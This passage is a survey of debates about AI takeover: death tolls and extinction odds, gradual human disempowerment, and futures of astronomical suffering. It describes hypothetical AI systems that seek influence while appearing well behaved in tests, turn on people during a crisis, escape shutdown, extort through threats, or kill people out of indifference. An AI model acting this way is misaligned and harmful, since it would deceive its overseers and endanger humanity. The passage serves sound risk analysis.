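The number of deaths depends heavily on how violent the takeover is, and Greenblatt says a takeover could kill most people or almost nobody. The chance of extinction depends mainly on whether the AI has any reason to spare people. The 12.5 per cent is the midpoint of the 10 to 15 per cent range given by a commenter on Redwood Research's notes, who shared many of Greenblatt's intuitions but could not honestly go higher.

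In an earlier discussion, Greenblatt gave a 50 per cent chance that a takeover would kill more than 99 per cent of people and, if it did, a two-thirds chance that it would kill everyone. Together these put the chance of extinction after a takeover at about 33 per cent. He later lowered the first estimate to perhaps 20 per cent.

### Soares and Christiano on why an AI would kill us

That discussion followed *But why would the AI kill us?* (Soares, 2023), which asks what an AI would do if it were truly indifferent to us. Soares answers that it would use living things for energy, because they contain more than it takes to collect. Even if it didn't, people would freeze once it enclosed the Sun to capture its light. It would also have a reason to get rid of people, since they had just built one superintelligence and might build a competitor.

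People haven't killed all the cows, but Soares says this is partly because we don't yet know how to turn a cow's parts into something more useful to us. The number of horses fell sharply after the invention of the car, and many of the remaining horses are alive because some people like them.

Christiano replied in the comments. He put the chance that a takeover kills billions at about 50 per cent, and thought Soares had done a poor job of explaining why it wasn't 1 per cent. He estimated that an AI would gain between a billionth and a trillionth more resources by killing people, and argued that even a very weak preference about people would outweigh a gain that small. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on protecting nature or respecting gods they don't believe in.

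Christiano thought three other causes of death were more likely than indifference. AI systems at war with one another might grab resources from people, because a few days' lead could decide which of them won, even if AI systems as a whole gained nothing. A weak AI might kill people to carry out threats, or because it had no other way to make them harmless. An AI might also want something that conflicts with our survival, such as turning the Earth in particular into a data centre.

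Soares expected any such wars to be short, because he thought a single AI could easily gain a decisive advantage. He also said that he had only been explaining what an indifferent AI would do, and that whether AI would be indifferent was a separate question. Christiano had largely accepted that account, and they disagree mainly about how likely an AI is to care a little about humans.

### Caring in the wrong way

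Christiano's main evidence is that humans, the only highly intelligent creatures we know, care a little about weaker ones. He thinks we would collectively spend more than a millionth of our resources on what they want. Human preferences are a jumble, and if an AI's are too, some small part of them could easily be kind. Developers also train AI systems to imitate people and to treat users well. Given such considerations, Christiano finds a 50 per cent chance that an AI would be indifferent to us plausible, but not a 99 per cent chance.

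Yudkowsky and Soares disagree because they think that AI is unlikely to care about us even a little, and that humans aren't the most efficient solution to almost any problem (*Resources for Chapter 5*, in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*). *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, also in the supplement, suggests that picking up a wide range of preferences from one's surroundings may be a human quirk, perhaps connected with peer pressure and our tribal past.

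Even if an AI did pick up a preference for "free people getting what they want", they expect its other preferences to distort it. People who love nature would probably still change it if they could, for example by removing parasites that eat animals alive. An AI that wanted to preserve humans might want to change us too.

Even without such edits, the AI could satisfy its preference in ways we would hate. It might grant every wish, including the first one anyone makes for humanity to be destroyed. It might hold people to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years. It might decide that nearly all living things count as people and build a paradise for nematode worms, the most numerous animals. In the exchange with Christiano, Soares added that an AI that liked something roughly human might prefer to build an improved imitation, which he would count as killing us.

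Christiano thinks this misrepresents how kindness works. Someone trying to help a creature will usually try something else if they see that it hates the proposed help. An AI would not need a complete theory of human flourishing to notice that people objected to being killed. This reply is strong if the AI cares about what existing people want, but much weaker if it merely likes human-shaped things. The evidence from humans doesn't show which kind of liking AI training would produce.

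The exchange led Soares to think it somewhat more plausible that an unaligned AI would keep existing people alive but warp them, rather than kill them. He and Yudkowsky still say in *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?* that extinction is "overwhelmingly more likely" than survival. They explain that their book's title doesn't express certainty, just as someone might shout "You'll die!" at a friend about to drink poison even though a brilliant doctor might conceivably save the friend.

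### Few deaths or nearly everyone

Levin, another critic, accepts parts of Greenblatt's approach but doubts that AI would kill a large share of humanity and then stop. Levin expects either relatively few deaths or extinction.

One reason is that people would fight back desperately if they saw the oceans starting to boil, and the AI would either lose or exterminate them to remove the threat. For billions to die as a side effect while the rest survived, the AI would have to care enough about people to take power without killing them, but not enough to mind the deaths that followed.

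Levin also argues that societies tend to hold out and then collapse suddenly. Hospitals keep deaths low in a pandemic until they are overwhelmed, and an army can protect civilians from massacre until it is defeated. He compares the range of outcomes to that of airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody. About half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board, and few kill around 35 or 50 per cent.

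Levin's main figures cover all the ways superintelligence might turn out, including those with no takeover:

- a 63 per cent chance that it kills less than 1 per cent of people;
- an 8 per cent chance that it kills between 1 and 99 per cent;
- a 29 per cent chance that it kills everyone, or keeps only a tiny fraction alive in zoo-like conditions.

If a takeover happens, he expects about 89 per cent of people to die on average, compared with Greenblatt's 50 per cent. The 29 per cent is not comparable with Greenblatt's 25 per cent chance of extinction, because it doesn't assume a takeover and it includes futures with a few survivors.

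The 89 per cent seems to come from treating every future in the last two groups as a takeover. Together they have a 37 per cent chance. If about half of humanity dies in the middle group, the expected share of humanity that dies across the two groups is 0.29 + 0.08 × 0.5 = 0.33, and 0.33 divided by 0.37 is 0.89. On this reading, Levin leaves out takeovers in which hardly anyone dies, and including them would lower the figure.

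His argument about resistance is a good reason to doubt that industry would quietly kill billions while leaving others alive. But it doesn't refute Greenblatt's average of 35 per cent dead in the cases where humanity survives, because nearly everyone could die in about a third of those cases and hardly anyone in the rest. The argument is also weak if the AI is so powerful that resistance wouldn't inconvenience it.

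### Someone else might pay

An AI that cared nothing for people might still keep them alive if somebody offered it something in return. Greenblatt has guessed that trade accounts for about 60 per cent of his case that AI would have a reason to spare us, and the AI's own preferences for the other 40 per cent.

In the simplest version, the AI expects to meet aliens as it spreads through space. Some of them might pay for living humans or recordings of human brains, so the AI keeps a supply. Soares finds it plausible that an AI would save people's brain states and sell them to aliens.

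A stranger version is acausal trade, in which two parties who can never communicate each act on a prediction of what the other will do. Suppose that in another branch of history, humans align their AI and come to own many galaxies. They simulate AIs that have just taken over a world like ours, and give ten real planets to each one that leaves its humans alone. An AI that had really taken over the Earth could not rule out being in one of these simulations. If it put the chance that it was in one at *p*, then by sparing us it would, on average, gain 10*p* planets and lose 1 − *p*. An AI that wanted as many planets as possible would spare us whenever *p* was above one in eleven, or about 9 per cent.

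The deal depends on somebody being able and willing to give the AI something in return. Soares suspects that humanity's success or failure is already close to settled. If success would take 75 lucky coin tosses, it happens in only about one in 4 × 10²² of the branches that start from the present, and the survivors could hardly offer enough to secure a single star for the losers. Supporters answer that the resources could come from histories that split from ours centuries ago, or from other species. But a rich civilisation might have better uses for its planets, and nobody alive today can bind it to a promise. The AI would also have to accept this unusual way of reasoning before it had done any harm.

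Aliens might not want us in particular. The commenter on Redwood Research's notes argued that for aliens to want us, they would have to be sad about the absence of humans even if a trillion happy beings existed elsewhere. The aliens might also be content with recordings of us, in which case the AI could scan everyone's brain and let the bodies die.

These arguments make certainty about extinction harder to defend, but they give little reason to be confident of survival. Greenblatt himself wrote in the discussion of *But why would the AI kill us?* that it "seems totally insane to depend on this". He has put the chance that AI would be kind enough to spare people without trade at somewhat over 50 per cent, which is close to the table's row with a 54 per cent chance of extinction.

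### Alive without power

Survival could take several forms. The AI could expand elsewhere and leave Earth untouched, with enough sunlight that daily life might continue much as before. It could keep people in a reserve, in shelters or something like a zoo, and use the rest of the planet. People could also live as uploads in a simulated world, perhaps with every comfort. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a grimmer version in which the first uploads to master their surroundings become permanent dictators of "some lonely clump of computers". A recording that nobody ever runs would not count as survival, and Greenblatt agrees.

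Most of these writers would call even the comfortable versions a catastrophe, mainly because of what humanity would lose beyond Earth. Yudkowsky and Soares say in *Won’t AIs care at least a little about humans?* that confining people to a terrarium would waste a universe they could have filled with "love and laughter and life". Christiano wants humanity to build a flourishing civilisation, not just to avoid dying. He also considers the probability of billions of deaths unacceptable whether it is 10, 50 or 90 per cent. Greenblatt likewise thinks moderate disagreements about the death toll should make little difference to what anyone does about AI.

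The death toll matters much more on a person-affecting view. One participant in the discussion of Soares's essay objected that most people care more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls the galaxies. If death after a takeover isn't nearly certain, it would be misleading to tell them it is, just as it would be misleading for climate activists to say that a missed emissions target would soon kill everyone. Soares doubted that most people's concerns are really so narrow, and thought they would realise on reflection that they care about more than that.

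The objection is fair, because people shouldn't base their fear of AI on a death toll they consider a side issue. Someone who cares only about people now alive could reasonably prefer a long, comfortable life on an untouched Earth to many futures in which humans stay in charge. But they would depend on the AI's goodwill for as long as they lived. If it later decided to use the Earth for something else, or to improve the Earth's inhabitants, they couldn't stop it.

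## Losing control gradually, without a takeover

People could also lose control of the future gradually, without any AI seizing power. Writers describe this process in different ways and disagree about whether it could happen even if every AI did what its user wanted.

### Values worn away by competition

In the "whimper" that Bostrom described in 2002, software minds that spend everything on growth gradually crowd out minds that also spend on play. This can happen even when the difference in growth is small. If both kinds start with equal wealth, and the growers' wealth rises by 10 per cent a year while the playful minds' wealth rises by 9 per cent, the playful minds' share of the total shrinks towards zero.

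| Years | Playful minds' share of all wealth |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 100 | 29% |
| 500 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.01% |

The playful minds lose nearly all their influence even though they never get poorer. Their wealth grows more than 5,000-fold in the first century alone.

Bostrom also cites an argument that a race to settle space could have a similar effect. The settlers who spread fastest would be those who put all their resources into launching more probes, and they might therefore use up the resources of the cosmos on expansion alone. He thinks such a process might be impossible to stop once it had begun, and that preventing it may be the only feasible protection.

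The argument's weak point is that competition penalises spending resources on play early, not loving play. A patient mind could invest all its resources for a thousand years and play afterwards. Its values would survive if the competition eventually ended and the mind still wanted to play.

### Getting what we measure

In *What failure looks like* (2019), Christiano applies a similar worry to ordinary institutions in the near future. He doubts that failure will look like a powerful, malicious AI taking its makers by surprise, and tells a story in two parts instead.

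The first part is about goals that are easy to measure. Persuading Bob to vote for Alice is one example, because you can try many messages and see which ones work. But no quick test can tell you whether you have helped Bob decide if Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants. Machine learning helps with both tasks, but much more with persuasion, because it can try an enormous number of strategies and keep whatever scores well.

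Christiano expects the same gap to appear across society. A police force that uses AI to reduce complaints and make people feel safe might start by preventing crime, but later find that hiding its failures and discouraging complaints improves the figures more. Investors might try to use their profits to change the world, but end up with advisers who only convince them that they have.

People would notice some of this and choose better measures. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model of incomplete goals, regular corrections like these were enough to prevent disaster, as long as people could keep up. Christiano expects them to fall behind because, as society becomes more complex, choosing the measures becomes too hard for unaided people. They then automate that task too, and the system that does it also has an easily measured goal.

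### Systems that fail together

The second part of Christiano's story involves AI systems that want influence. Training tries out many ways of behaving and keeps those that perform well. A system that wanted influence would have a reason to perform well, because that is how systems get deployed. Training might therefore keep it, and testing for good behaviour might only train it to appear well behaved.

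Christiano says he doesn't know how often this would happen, but he finds it very plausible that it would happen by default. He sees some reason for hope because training changes systems gradually, so they might acquire roughly the right goals before they are sophisticated enough for seeking influence to improve their scores.

At first, the influence-seekers would make themselves useful. Occasionally one would fail badly. For example, an automated company might take its customers' money and disappear. If people dealt with small failures efficiently, they might never experience a medium-sized failure that frightened them into doing more.

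The catastrophe would probably come during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A few automated systems would go wrong, worsening the crisis and causing other systems to fail. Past a certain point, people could no longer recover, and the influence-seekers would have no further reason to cooperate with them. People could also lose control quietly. For example, military leaders might give an order one day and find that it isn't carried out.

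This ending is an AI takeover, even if no system planned it and no single system ends up in control. The gradual part is the growing dependence on automation that makes the takeover possible.

### The production web

Andrew Critch, who co-wrote the taxonomy of extinction stories, wanted an example in which no particular person or machine is to blame. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), he imagines software that can do most of a manager's job. Companies that don't use it fall behind. Before long, highly automated companies in materials, property, construction and utilities trade mainly with one another and with robotic factories that can build almost anything. Together they form a "production web" that needs nothing from companies outside it.

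For a while people benefit from this. Workers retire on generous terms and goods are very cheap, which makes it hard to show a court that the companies are doing harm. Board members can no longer tell whether their companies are serving humanity or only appeasing it. By the time everyone agrees that something has gone wrong, people depend on the companies for their basic needs, and the companies' facilities are too well defended to shut down. The companies keep using up farmland, drinking water and oxygen until nobody can survive.

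Critch retells the story with different details. In one version, software replaces engineers before managers. In another, banks automate themselves and governments demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules boom, and stricter ones have to relax theirs or fall behind. The ending is the same each time because the pressure to produce more remains. Critch compares this to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and that person catches up, so it can be easier to change the whole group's plan than to keep one person away. Likewise, reforming a single company might achieve little if competitors took its place.

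But it isn't clear why the companies would keep producing once it benefited nobody. A company that served its shareholders would produce things to benefit them, so it wouldn't use up the oxygen they need. Critch's answer seems to be that the companies' real objectives lie in opaque networks that earlier training tuned for productive business practices. If so, the companies are dangerous because they are misaligned, and competition only explains how they became powerful.

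### The case for gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose their influence even if no AI system set out to take it. Their argument has six steps.

1. **Large social systems broadly serve people, but nothing guarantees that they will.** Markets have supported slavery, and governments have murdered their own citizens.
2. **People influence these systems by choice and by being needed.** They vote, strike and boycott. They also supply the labour, which earns about 60 per cent of American national income, and most of the demand, since consumer spending is about 70 per cent.
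3. **If AI replaces people's work and thinking, both kinds of influence weaken.** A strike achieves nothing if the employer doesn't need the strikers.
4. **AI will pursue harmful incentives more effectively.** Companies already profit from addictive products, for example, and AI could make these more addictive.
5. **Trouble in one system spreads to the others.** The tobacco industry spent decades using its money to influence both governments and public attitudes.
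6. **If all the systems drift away from people's interests together, people end up disempowered.** They might eventually lack the means to survive.

The argument depends mostly on the second step, and the best evidence for that step comes from states funded mainly by oil revenue. A government that doesn't need taxes from its citizens can be less responsive to them, as long as it keeps powerful groups such as the army loyal. AI could make a government even less dependent on people by replacing soldiers and police officers, who can refuse orders.

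Culture has also depended on people to create and spread it. An ideology that destroyed the communities that believed in it usually disappeared with them, which limited how harmful it could become. If AI systems could create and spread ideas among themselves, a harmful ideology could outlive its human followers.

Earlier machines mostly replaced particular tasks. A calculator does arithmetic, but somebody still has to know which sum to do. AI may eventually do both. The change could look harmless at first. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues include in their paper, wages rise early in automation, then collapse before automation is complete.

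### One country's story

An imaginary country shows how the three systems might affect one another. It has a national income of 100, and its government taxes all income at 30 per cent. AI then triples national income but replaces most workers. The government uses the extra revenue to pay those workers a dividend.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Wages | 60 | 15 |
| Profits | 40 | 285 |
| Tax revenue | 30 | 90 |
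| Share of tax revenue that comes from wages | 60% | 5% |
| Dividend to workers | 0 | 60 |
| Workers' income after tax, with the dividend | 42 | 70.5 |

Workers are about two-thirds better off, and the government still has 30 left for everything else. Most workers would probably vote for this. But 85 per cent of their income now comes from the government, which gets almost nothing from their work. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden. Using the state to correct the economy makes people more dependent on it at a time when it is becoming less dependent on them.

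Culture then changes as well. People get much of their news, advice and companionship from AI systems, and the companies that own those systems also pay most of the country's taxes. When a political party proposes slowing automation, the companies say, correctly, that this would reduce the dividend. Many people are also fond of their AI companions, and the proposal fails.

Some years later, the government cuts the dividend from 60 to 30 to fund a military build-up. Workers now have 40.5, slightly less than they started with. They can't strike, and the government can use automated police to break up protests without the risk that officers might sympathise with the crowd. The workers can still vote the government out if elections are fair and they can find out what is happening, but the government now has less to fear from rigging an election.

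The example depends heavily on who owns the companies. If workers owned a quarter of them, they would receive about 50 in after-tax profits, whatever the government did with the dividend.

### Decisive and accumulative risk

Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive risk, where catastrophe comes from abrupt, large-scale events, from accumulative risk, where it comes from a build-up of smaller disruptions. Climate change builds up in a similar way, since each emission makes very little difference but the total may do irreversible damage.

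Her example is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and not many new ones have appeared. Fabricated videos and personalised propaganda have made reasonable public debate almost impossible. Criminals use networks of hacked household devices to attack power grids, small laboratories can make dangerous pathogens, and people who suspect they are under surveillance censor themselves. Society might cope with any one of these problems, but they make each other worse. For example, a blackout is harder to manage when the government has lost the public's trust.

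Kasirzadeh's route ends with society breaking down, whereas the one Kulveit and colleagues describe could end with a society that works extremely well but no longer serves people. Backup power stations and better security would help prevent the 2040 crisis, but they would do nothing for the workers in the imaginary country, because nothing there has broken.

### Would obedient AI prevent it?

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson (2025) finds the argument convincing only if the AI is misaligned or a small group of people ends up with the power. He guesses that a future where all humans lose power even though researchers have solved alignment is about a tenth as likely as either of those outcomes.

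His main objection is economic. If machines do all the work and earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. Even if AI systems earned wages, competition among easily copied workers might keep those wages very low, and governments could tax them. The owners would also choose what to buy, including what to read and watch, so he expects them to keep their influence over culture.

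Owning capital may not be enough to keep people in control. Kulveit and colleagues cite a comparison with England's landed aristocracy, which began the Industrial Revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. Because the entrepreneurs were also people, this example of one group displacing another doesn't show that machines would displace all people.

Davidson also asks how the most powerful people would lose control. Perhaps a few dozen people run the leading governments and AI companies. If their AI advisers were honest, these people would see the loss of control coming, and there are few enough of them to make a deal to prevent it.

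In a discussion of *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, one of the paper's authors replied that he wasn't certain, but good advice might not be enough. His example was an arms race among several small states, each with a brilliant, loyal AI diplomat. The diplomats might negotiate an end to it, or they might use threats and commitments so sophisticated that a settlement became harder to reach. He thought the disagreement was about whether such problems get easier or harder as everyone gets smarter.

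The same problem can arise between two companies whose AI managers do exactly what their boards ask. If both boards review their manager's decisions every week, each company earns 10. If only one board stops its reviews, its company can act faster and earns 12, while its rival earns 4. If both stop, they earn 6 each. Each board therefore earns more by stopping, whatever the other does, but both would earn more under a binding agreement to keep reviewing than if both stopped. Whether they can make such an agreement depends on the law and on trust, which more obedient managers wouldn't provide.

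Davidson's argument is the stronger one where a few leaders deal with one another repeatedly, because each can punish the others for cheating. His objection is weaker for thousands of companies in dozens of countries. Even so, it suggests that all humans are much less likely to lose power than most of them are, though the workers in the imaginary country would lose it in either case.

He found one version more convincing than he had expected. In it, AI systems don't seek power, but they have preferences of their own and aren't fully honest. About 20 leading AI companies compete across several geopolitical blocs. People who give their AI systems more freedom get ahead, and they come to believe that giving AI this freedom is right. They say it isn't their place to judge an AI that wants to spend resources on paperclips. People who disapprove start fewer AI companies, so their share of the economy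 shrinks.

Davidson doubts that such mild misalignment would last, because people would have millions of very fast AI systems working on alignment. These systems would fix the problem if they were helpful enough, and if they were sabotaging the work, the danger would be an ordinary takeover. He allows that AI could remain mildly misaligned, particularly if companies knew how to build honest AI but customers didn't want it.

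### Would people notice and stop it?

Davidson thinks a gradual loss of influence is less urgent than a coup because people could study it as it happened and respond with better tools than they have today. More people would also want to stop it as the harm spread.

*What failure looks like* describes why that might fail. Many people would vaguely sense that something was wrong, and some would join reform movements, but these would mostly aim at the wrong things. Experts would honestly disagree, because people would be getting richer and the damage would look much like ordinary corporate lobbying. Some countries might slow down and then fall behind.

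How far a cautious country falls behind matters a great deal. If two countries start level and the cautious one grows at 2 per cent a year while the other grows at 5 per cent, the faster-growing economy will be about 1.8 times as large after 20 years. Voters in a safe country might accept that gap in exchange for keeping control, but a government with a hostile neighbour might not.

In his essay *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Zvi Mowshowitz points out that the loss of control is gradual only compared with the standard takeover stories, and might take just a few years.

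The philosopher Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kasirzadeh, like Kulveit and colleagues, describes societies sliding towards disaster without serious opposition. In their scenarios, every feedback loop makes things worse, but historically people have also fought over new technologies and changed how they were used. Jedlička cites the historian Alex Roland, who says that a technology opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it.

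Jedlička adds that people respond to what they believe about AI as well as to what it does. If enough customers think a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it fails, even if it was sound. Similarly, expecting very powerful AI could lead people into political conflict before the technology arrives. That possibility makes a smooth, gradual loss of control less likely, though the conflict could itself be dangerous.

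This criticism is fair to how the scenarios read, but less fair to the argument of Kulveit and colleagues, who do discuss resistance and claim that competitors would displace those who resist. The main disagreement is about whether resistance or competition is stronger, and neither side has measured this. A commenter on their paper wanted more concrete scenarios and more empirical claims, and Davidson had much the same complaint.

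In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan consider advanced AI transformative, but expect the speed of its effects to be limited more by how fast people and organisations change than by how fast the technology improves. They criticise the view that superintelligence will simply remove these limits. They see existing institutions as a source of stability but in need of serious reform, and society's resilience as the most neglected protection. Their argument builds on Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which puts AI in the same broad class as electricity and the internet.

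Kapoor and colleagues give good reason to doubt that people will lose control to AI quickly. If they are right, people would have longer to notice the change and respond. But slow adoption can still end in dependence, as it did with electricity. The human steps that slow AI adoption are often the ones that give people influence, and companies have a financial reason to remove them. Kapoor and colleagues also call for institutional reform, which suggests that they don't expect institutions to cope without it.

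Kulveit and colleagues suggest reforms, including measuring AI's share of the economy, taxing its revenue and requiring human oversight of critical decisions. They expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps, because any limit that means giving up something valuable creates a reason to get around it. They also say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

### A catastrophe or a choice?

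Davidson thinks it could be a grave mistake *not* to hand control to AI if the AI is well aligned, because people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent. He suggests that once much better decision-makers exist, insisting that humans decide might be like letting a ten-year-old make the big decisions.

People can, however, delegate a decision without losing control of it. A client who understands little of what a lawyer does can still dismiss the lawyer. People could hand nearly all their decisions to AI and remain in control in this sense, if they could find out how things were going and change their minds.

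It is harder to say what people have chosen when each step is voluntary but the result is not. The workers in the imaginary country voted for a dividend and ended up with a government that could ignore them, which they had not voted for. Both boards stopped their weekly reviews willingly, though each would have preferred that neither stop. The outcome would be much closer to a legitimate transfer of power if people understood where the steps led and could have refused without ruin, but none of the stories above meets that standard.

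How bad the result is also depends on the standard used to judge it. People now alive might live longer and better than anyone before them, even if the machines used the rest of the universe for calculations that nobody valued.

### What would make it permanent

These futures are existential catastrophes only if they last. People have lost their influence many times, to empires, dictators and monopolies, and have often regained some of it, partly because workers could stop working and soldiers could change sides. Kulveit and colleagues point out that even the worst regimes needed people, and that systems that failed to meet basic human needs eventually collapsed.

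Each of these remedies works only if someone needs the people who use it. An economy that maintained itself and had machines to defend it could keep running indefinitely even if people's needs went unmet. In Critch's version with the automated banks, governments could shut down the production web only by fighting a civil war against the companies and everyone who relied on them for survival, so the chance to turn back would be gone before anyone tried.

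A collapse like Kasirzadeh's would be permanent for other reasons. Bostrom noted that survivors might have trouble rebuilding because earlier generations had used up the most accessible coal, oil and minerals, although preserved knowledge would help. Without such an obstacle, humanity might recover from even a terrible collapse over a few centuries.

If the AI systems remain obedient, it is hardest to explain why the loss of control would be permanent. As long as they follow someone's orders, that person could give power back, so the loss is not yet irreversible for humanity as a whole. It would become irreversible only if the systems stopped obeying or their owners were caught in a competition that none of them could ever risk leaving. An owner who won the competition could leave it, but would then rule everyone else and might see no reason to give power back.

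## Futures worse than extinction

If AI fills the universe with squiggles, everything people might have done with it is lost, but squiggles don't suffer, so the seven-bin scale ranks that future no lower than an empty universe. A future with enormous numbers of minds living in misery could be much worse. Misaligned AI might create one whether or not it killed everyone first.

Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, define a suffering risk, or s-risk, as the risk of severe suffering on an astronomical scale, far exceeding all the suffering there has been on Earth. They argue that a civilisation could have a fate worse than extinction, just as individuals often regard some conditions as worse than death. In one survey they cite, most severely ill hospital patients said that depending on a feeding tube or being unable to get out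 of bed would be worse than death. These answers were partly guesses about what such a life would be like, but some people in very bad health do choose euthanasia where it is legal.

### Less than nothing

This comparison measures futures against a universe with no sentient beings, which is different from human extinction. If people died out tomorrow, wild animals would still starve and eat one another alive. If machines had killed the people, the machines might suffer too. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016) points out that futures without humans could differ enormously in how much suffering they contain. The center is a research group that tries to prevent futures with enormous suffering, and Sotala and Gloor worked there under its earlier name.

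In their simplest calculation, a mostly happy life counts as +1, a mostly unhappy life as −1, and a life that never happens as 0. They distinguish three kinds of bad outcome, which can overlap:

- **Astronomical suffering:** at some time, part of the population suffers so much that it outweighs all the suffering in Earth's history.
- **Net suffering:** at some time, unhappy lives outnumber happy ones.
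- **Pan-generational net suffering:** unhappy lives outnumber happy ones among everyone who will ever live.

By this count, only pan-generational net suffering makes the whole future worse than an empty universe. According to one published estimate, a single star could support 10²⁵ minds. If one in a billion of them lived in torment, 10¹⁶ minds would be suffering, more than a million times the number of people now alive. That would be suffering on an astronomical scale, but a classical utilitarian would still consider the future superb if all the other minds were happy.

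### How ethics moves the line

Many people think misery matters more than happiness. If one miserable life offsets *w* happy ones, a future is worse than nothing when the share of miserable lives exceeds 1/(1 + *w*).

| Happy lives needed to balance one miserable life | Share of miserable lives above which the future is worse than nothing |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 9% |
| 100 | 1% |
| 1 million | One in a million |
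| No number is enough | Zero |

The last row fits the view that no amount of happiness can make up for torture. On that view, a galaxy of happy minds could be worse than an empty one if even one mind in it were tortured.

Other views reach similar conclusions by giving less weight to happiness. According to a principle called the Asymmetry, it is bad to create a miserable life but at best neutral to create a happy one, so new happy lives can't make up for new miserable ones. Gloor has also described a view on which happiness is just the absence of suffering, and pleasure is good only because it distracts us from our discomforts and cravings. If that is right, no future can be better than an empty universe.

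Few people would accept this last conclusion, since it implies that a trillion joyful lives containing one headache would be worse than no lives at all. But even someone who did could object to an AI killing everyone, because although never having existed harms nobody, people who exist can have a strong claim not to be killed against their wishes.

Because nearly every moral view counts severe suffering as bad, Sotala and Gloor recommend looking for measures that reduce suffering risks without making extinction more likely, or that reduce extinction risk without making severe suffering more likely. These views conflict over a measure only when it reduces one risk but increases the other.

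### Suffering as a by-product

An AI might cause suffering because doing so is an efficient way to get something else done. Pain seems to have evolved because it guides behaviour, and a superintelligence that needed billions of robots or programs to work for it might find pain useful for the same reason.

The workers might not get any happiness in return. Sotala and Gloor cite a theory that negative emotions prompt specific reactions, such as fleeing in fear, while positive emotions encourage open-ended activities, such as play, that build skills and friendships. An AI that gave each worker a fixed job and all the supplies it needed might have a use for fear but not for joy. If so, even a paperclip maximiser could make the universe worse than an empty one, because of its workers' suffering.

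Simulations are another possible source of suffering. An AI might simulate people in enough detail to make them conscious, study how they behave and then delete them. Bostrom calls this mind crime. An AI might also simulate the evolution of life on other planets to predict what sort of aliens it would meet, and each simulation could repeat hundreds of millions of years of hunger and disease.

How much suffering this would cause depends on which programs can suffer. If very simple ones can, an indifferent AI could accidentally create vast numbers of suffering programs. If suffering requires a particular kind of self-awareness, few or no programs might suffer, and Soares, who expects AI systems to rarely be conscious, has less reason to worry. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* adds that much depends on how hard it is to design digital workers that don't suffer.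 The problem is unlikely to arise if this is very easy, but if it takes effort, an AI that doesn't care about suffering has no reason to try.

Even an AI that cares about suffering might not make the effort to prevent it. Bostrom estimated that each second of delay in settling space loses 10¹⁴ potential lives. Suppose a classical utilitarian AI took this estimate literally and needed a day to redesign its robots so that fewer would suffer. The delay would lose about 9 × 10¹⁸ happy lives. If happy and miserable lives counted equally, the AI would keep the old design unless the new one prevented more than 9 × 10¹⁸ miserable lives.

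### Threats

An AI could also threaten to cause suffering in order to extort another agent. For example, one AI might want to turn galaxies into paperclips, while another owns many galaxies and cares about suffering. The first could threaten to create a trillion tormented minds unless the second gave up some of its territory. Caring about suffering makes an agent easier to blackmail, because the same threat wouldn't work on a rival paperclip maximiser that didn't care what happened to the minds.

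Both AIs would be better off with a settlement, since tormenting a trillion minds uses resources that could have made paperclips. But the same is true of both sides in many wars, and the Center on Long-Term Risk argues that the known causes of war between rational opponents would also apply to AI systems. The second AI might think the threat was a bluff, or refuse all threats to discourage others. The first might have bound itself in advance to carry out the threat, because otherwise nobody would have believed it.

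Taylor's *Measurement Research Agenda* says the Center on Long-Term Risk is primarily concerned with suffering created deliberately in conflicts between advanced AI systems. One remedy the center studies is a "safe Pareto improvement", a change to the way agents bargain that leaves every side better off whatever their original strategies were. For example, two AIs might agree beforehand that if their talks broke down, they would renegotiate instead of carrying out their threats. The center has also examined why an AI might refuse such an arrangement. Making failure less harmful gives each side a reason to demand more, and an AI may refuse in order to look tough.

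People now alive could become hostages. In his notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt mentions that an AI might harm humans to pressure someone else who cares about them, or because someone else paid it to. He expects this would probably be worse for the victims than death, but he finds it unclear why anyone would take such an interest in a powerless group.

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Model Persona Research Agenda* (2026) extends the concern to AI systems that are cruel even when they are not in a conflict. Training might produce spite, sadism or an urge to punish, all of which exist in humans and in the text humans write. The agenda describes a misaligned AI that is indifferent to us as preferable to a malicious one, even though in most takeover stories the AI kills everyone out of indifference.

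### Near misses

A near miss is an AI whose goals concern minds like ours but are wrong in some essential way. An essay on the website Reducing Suffering gives two examples.

In the first case, people express everything humanity values as a single quantity, *V*, and build an AI to maximize it. A cosmic ray or a programming error then flips the sign of *V* in the AI's goal, so the AI minimizes *V* instead. The more accurately *V* describes human values, the more precisely the AI can produce what people hate most.

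In the second case, people ask an AI to fill the universe with happy creatures, but its concept of a happy mind is slightly wrong, and the minds it creates have severe depression, anxiety or schizophrenia. Because nobody is aiming at suffering, each mind suffers much less than in the reversed-sign case, but suffering could still fill the universe.

A paperclip maximiser would have no reason to create any of these minds for their own sake. If the AI in the second example made 10³⁰ minds and each life counted as −1, the total would be −10³⁰, while paperclips made without suffering would count as zero. The second AI fills the universe with creatures that can suffer because it is much closer to what its designers wanted.

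In 2019, OpenAI researchers meant to train a language model to avoid text that people rated poorly, but a bug reversed a sign and trained it to produce as much of that text as possible. Independent checks should catch most such bugs, and the essay calls its reversed-sign case a toy example that is hopefully unrealistic. Mistakes about what happiness is would be harder to catch, because the AI could pass every test based on the same mistake.

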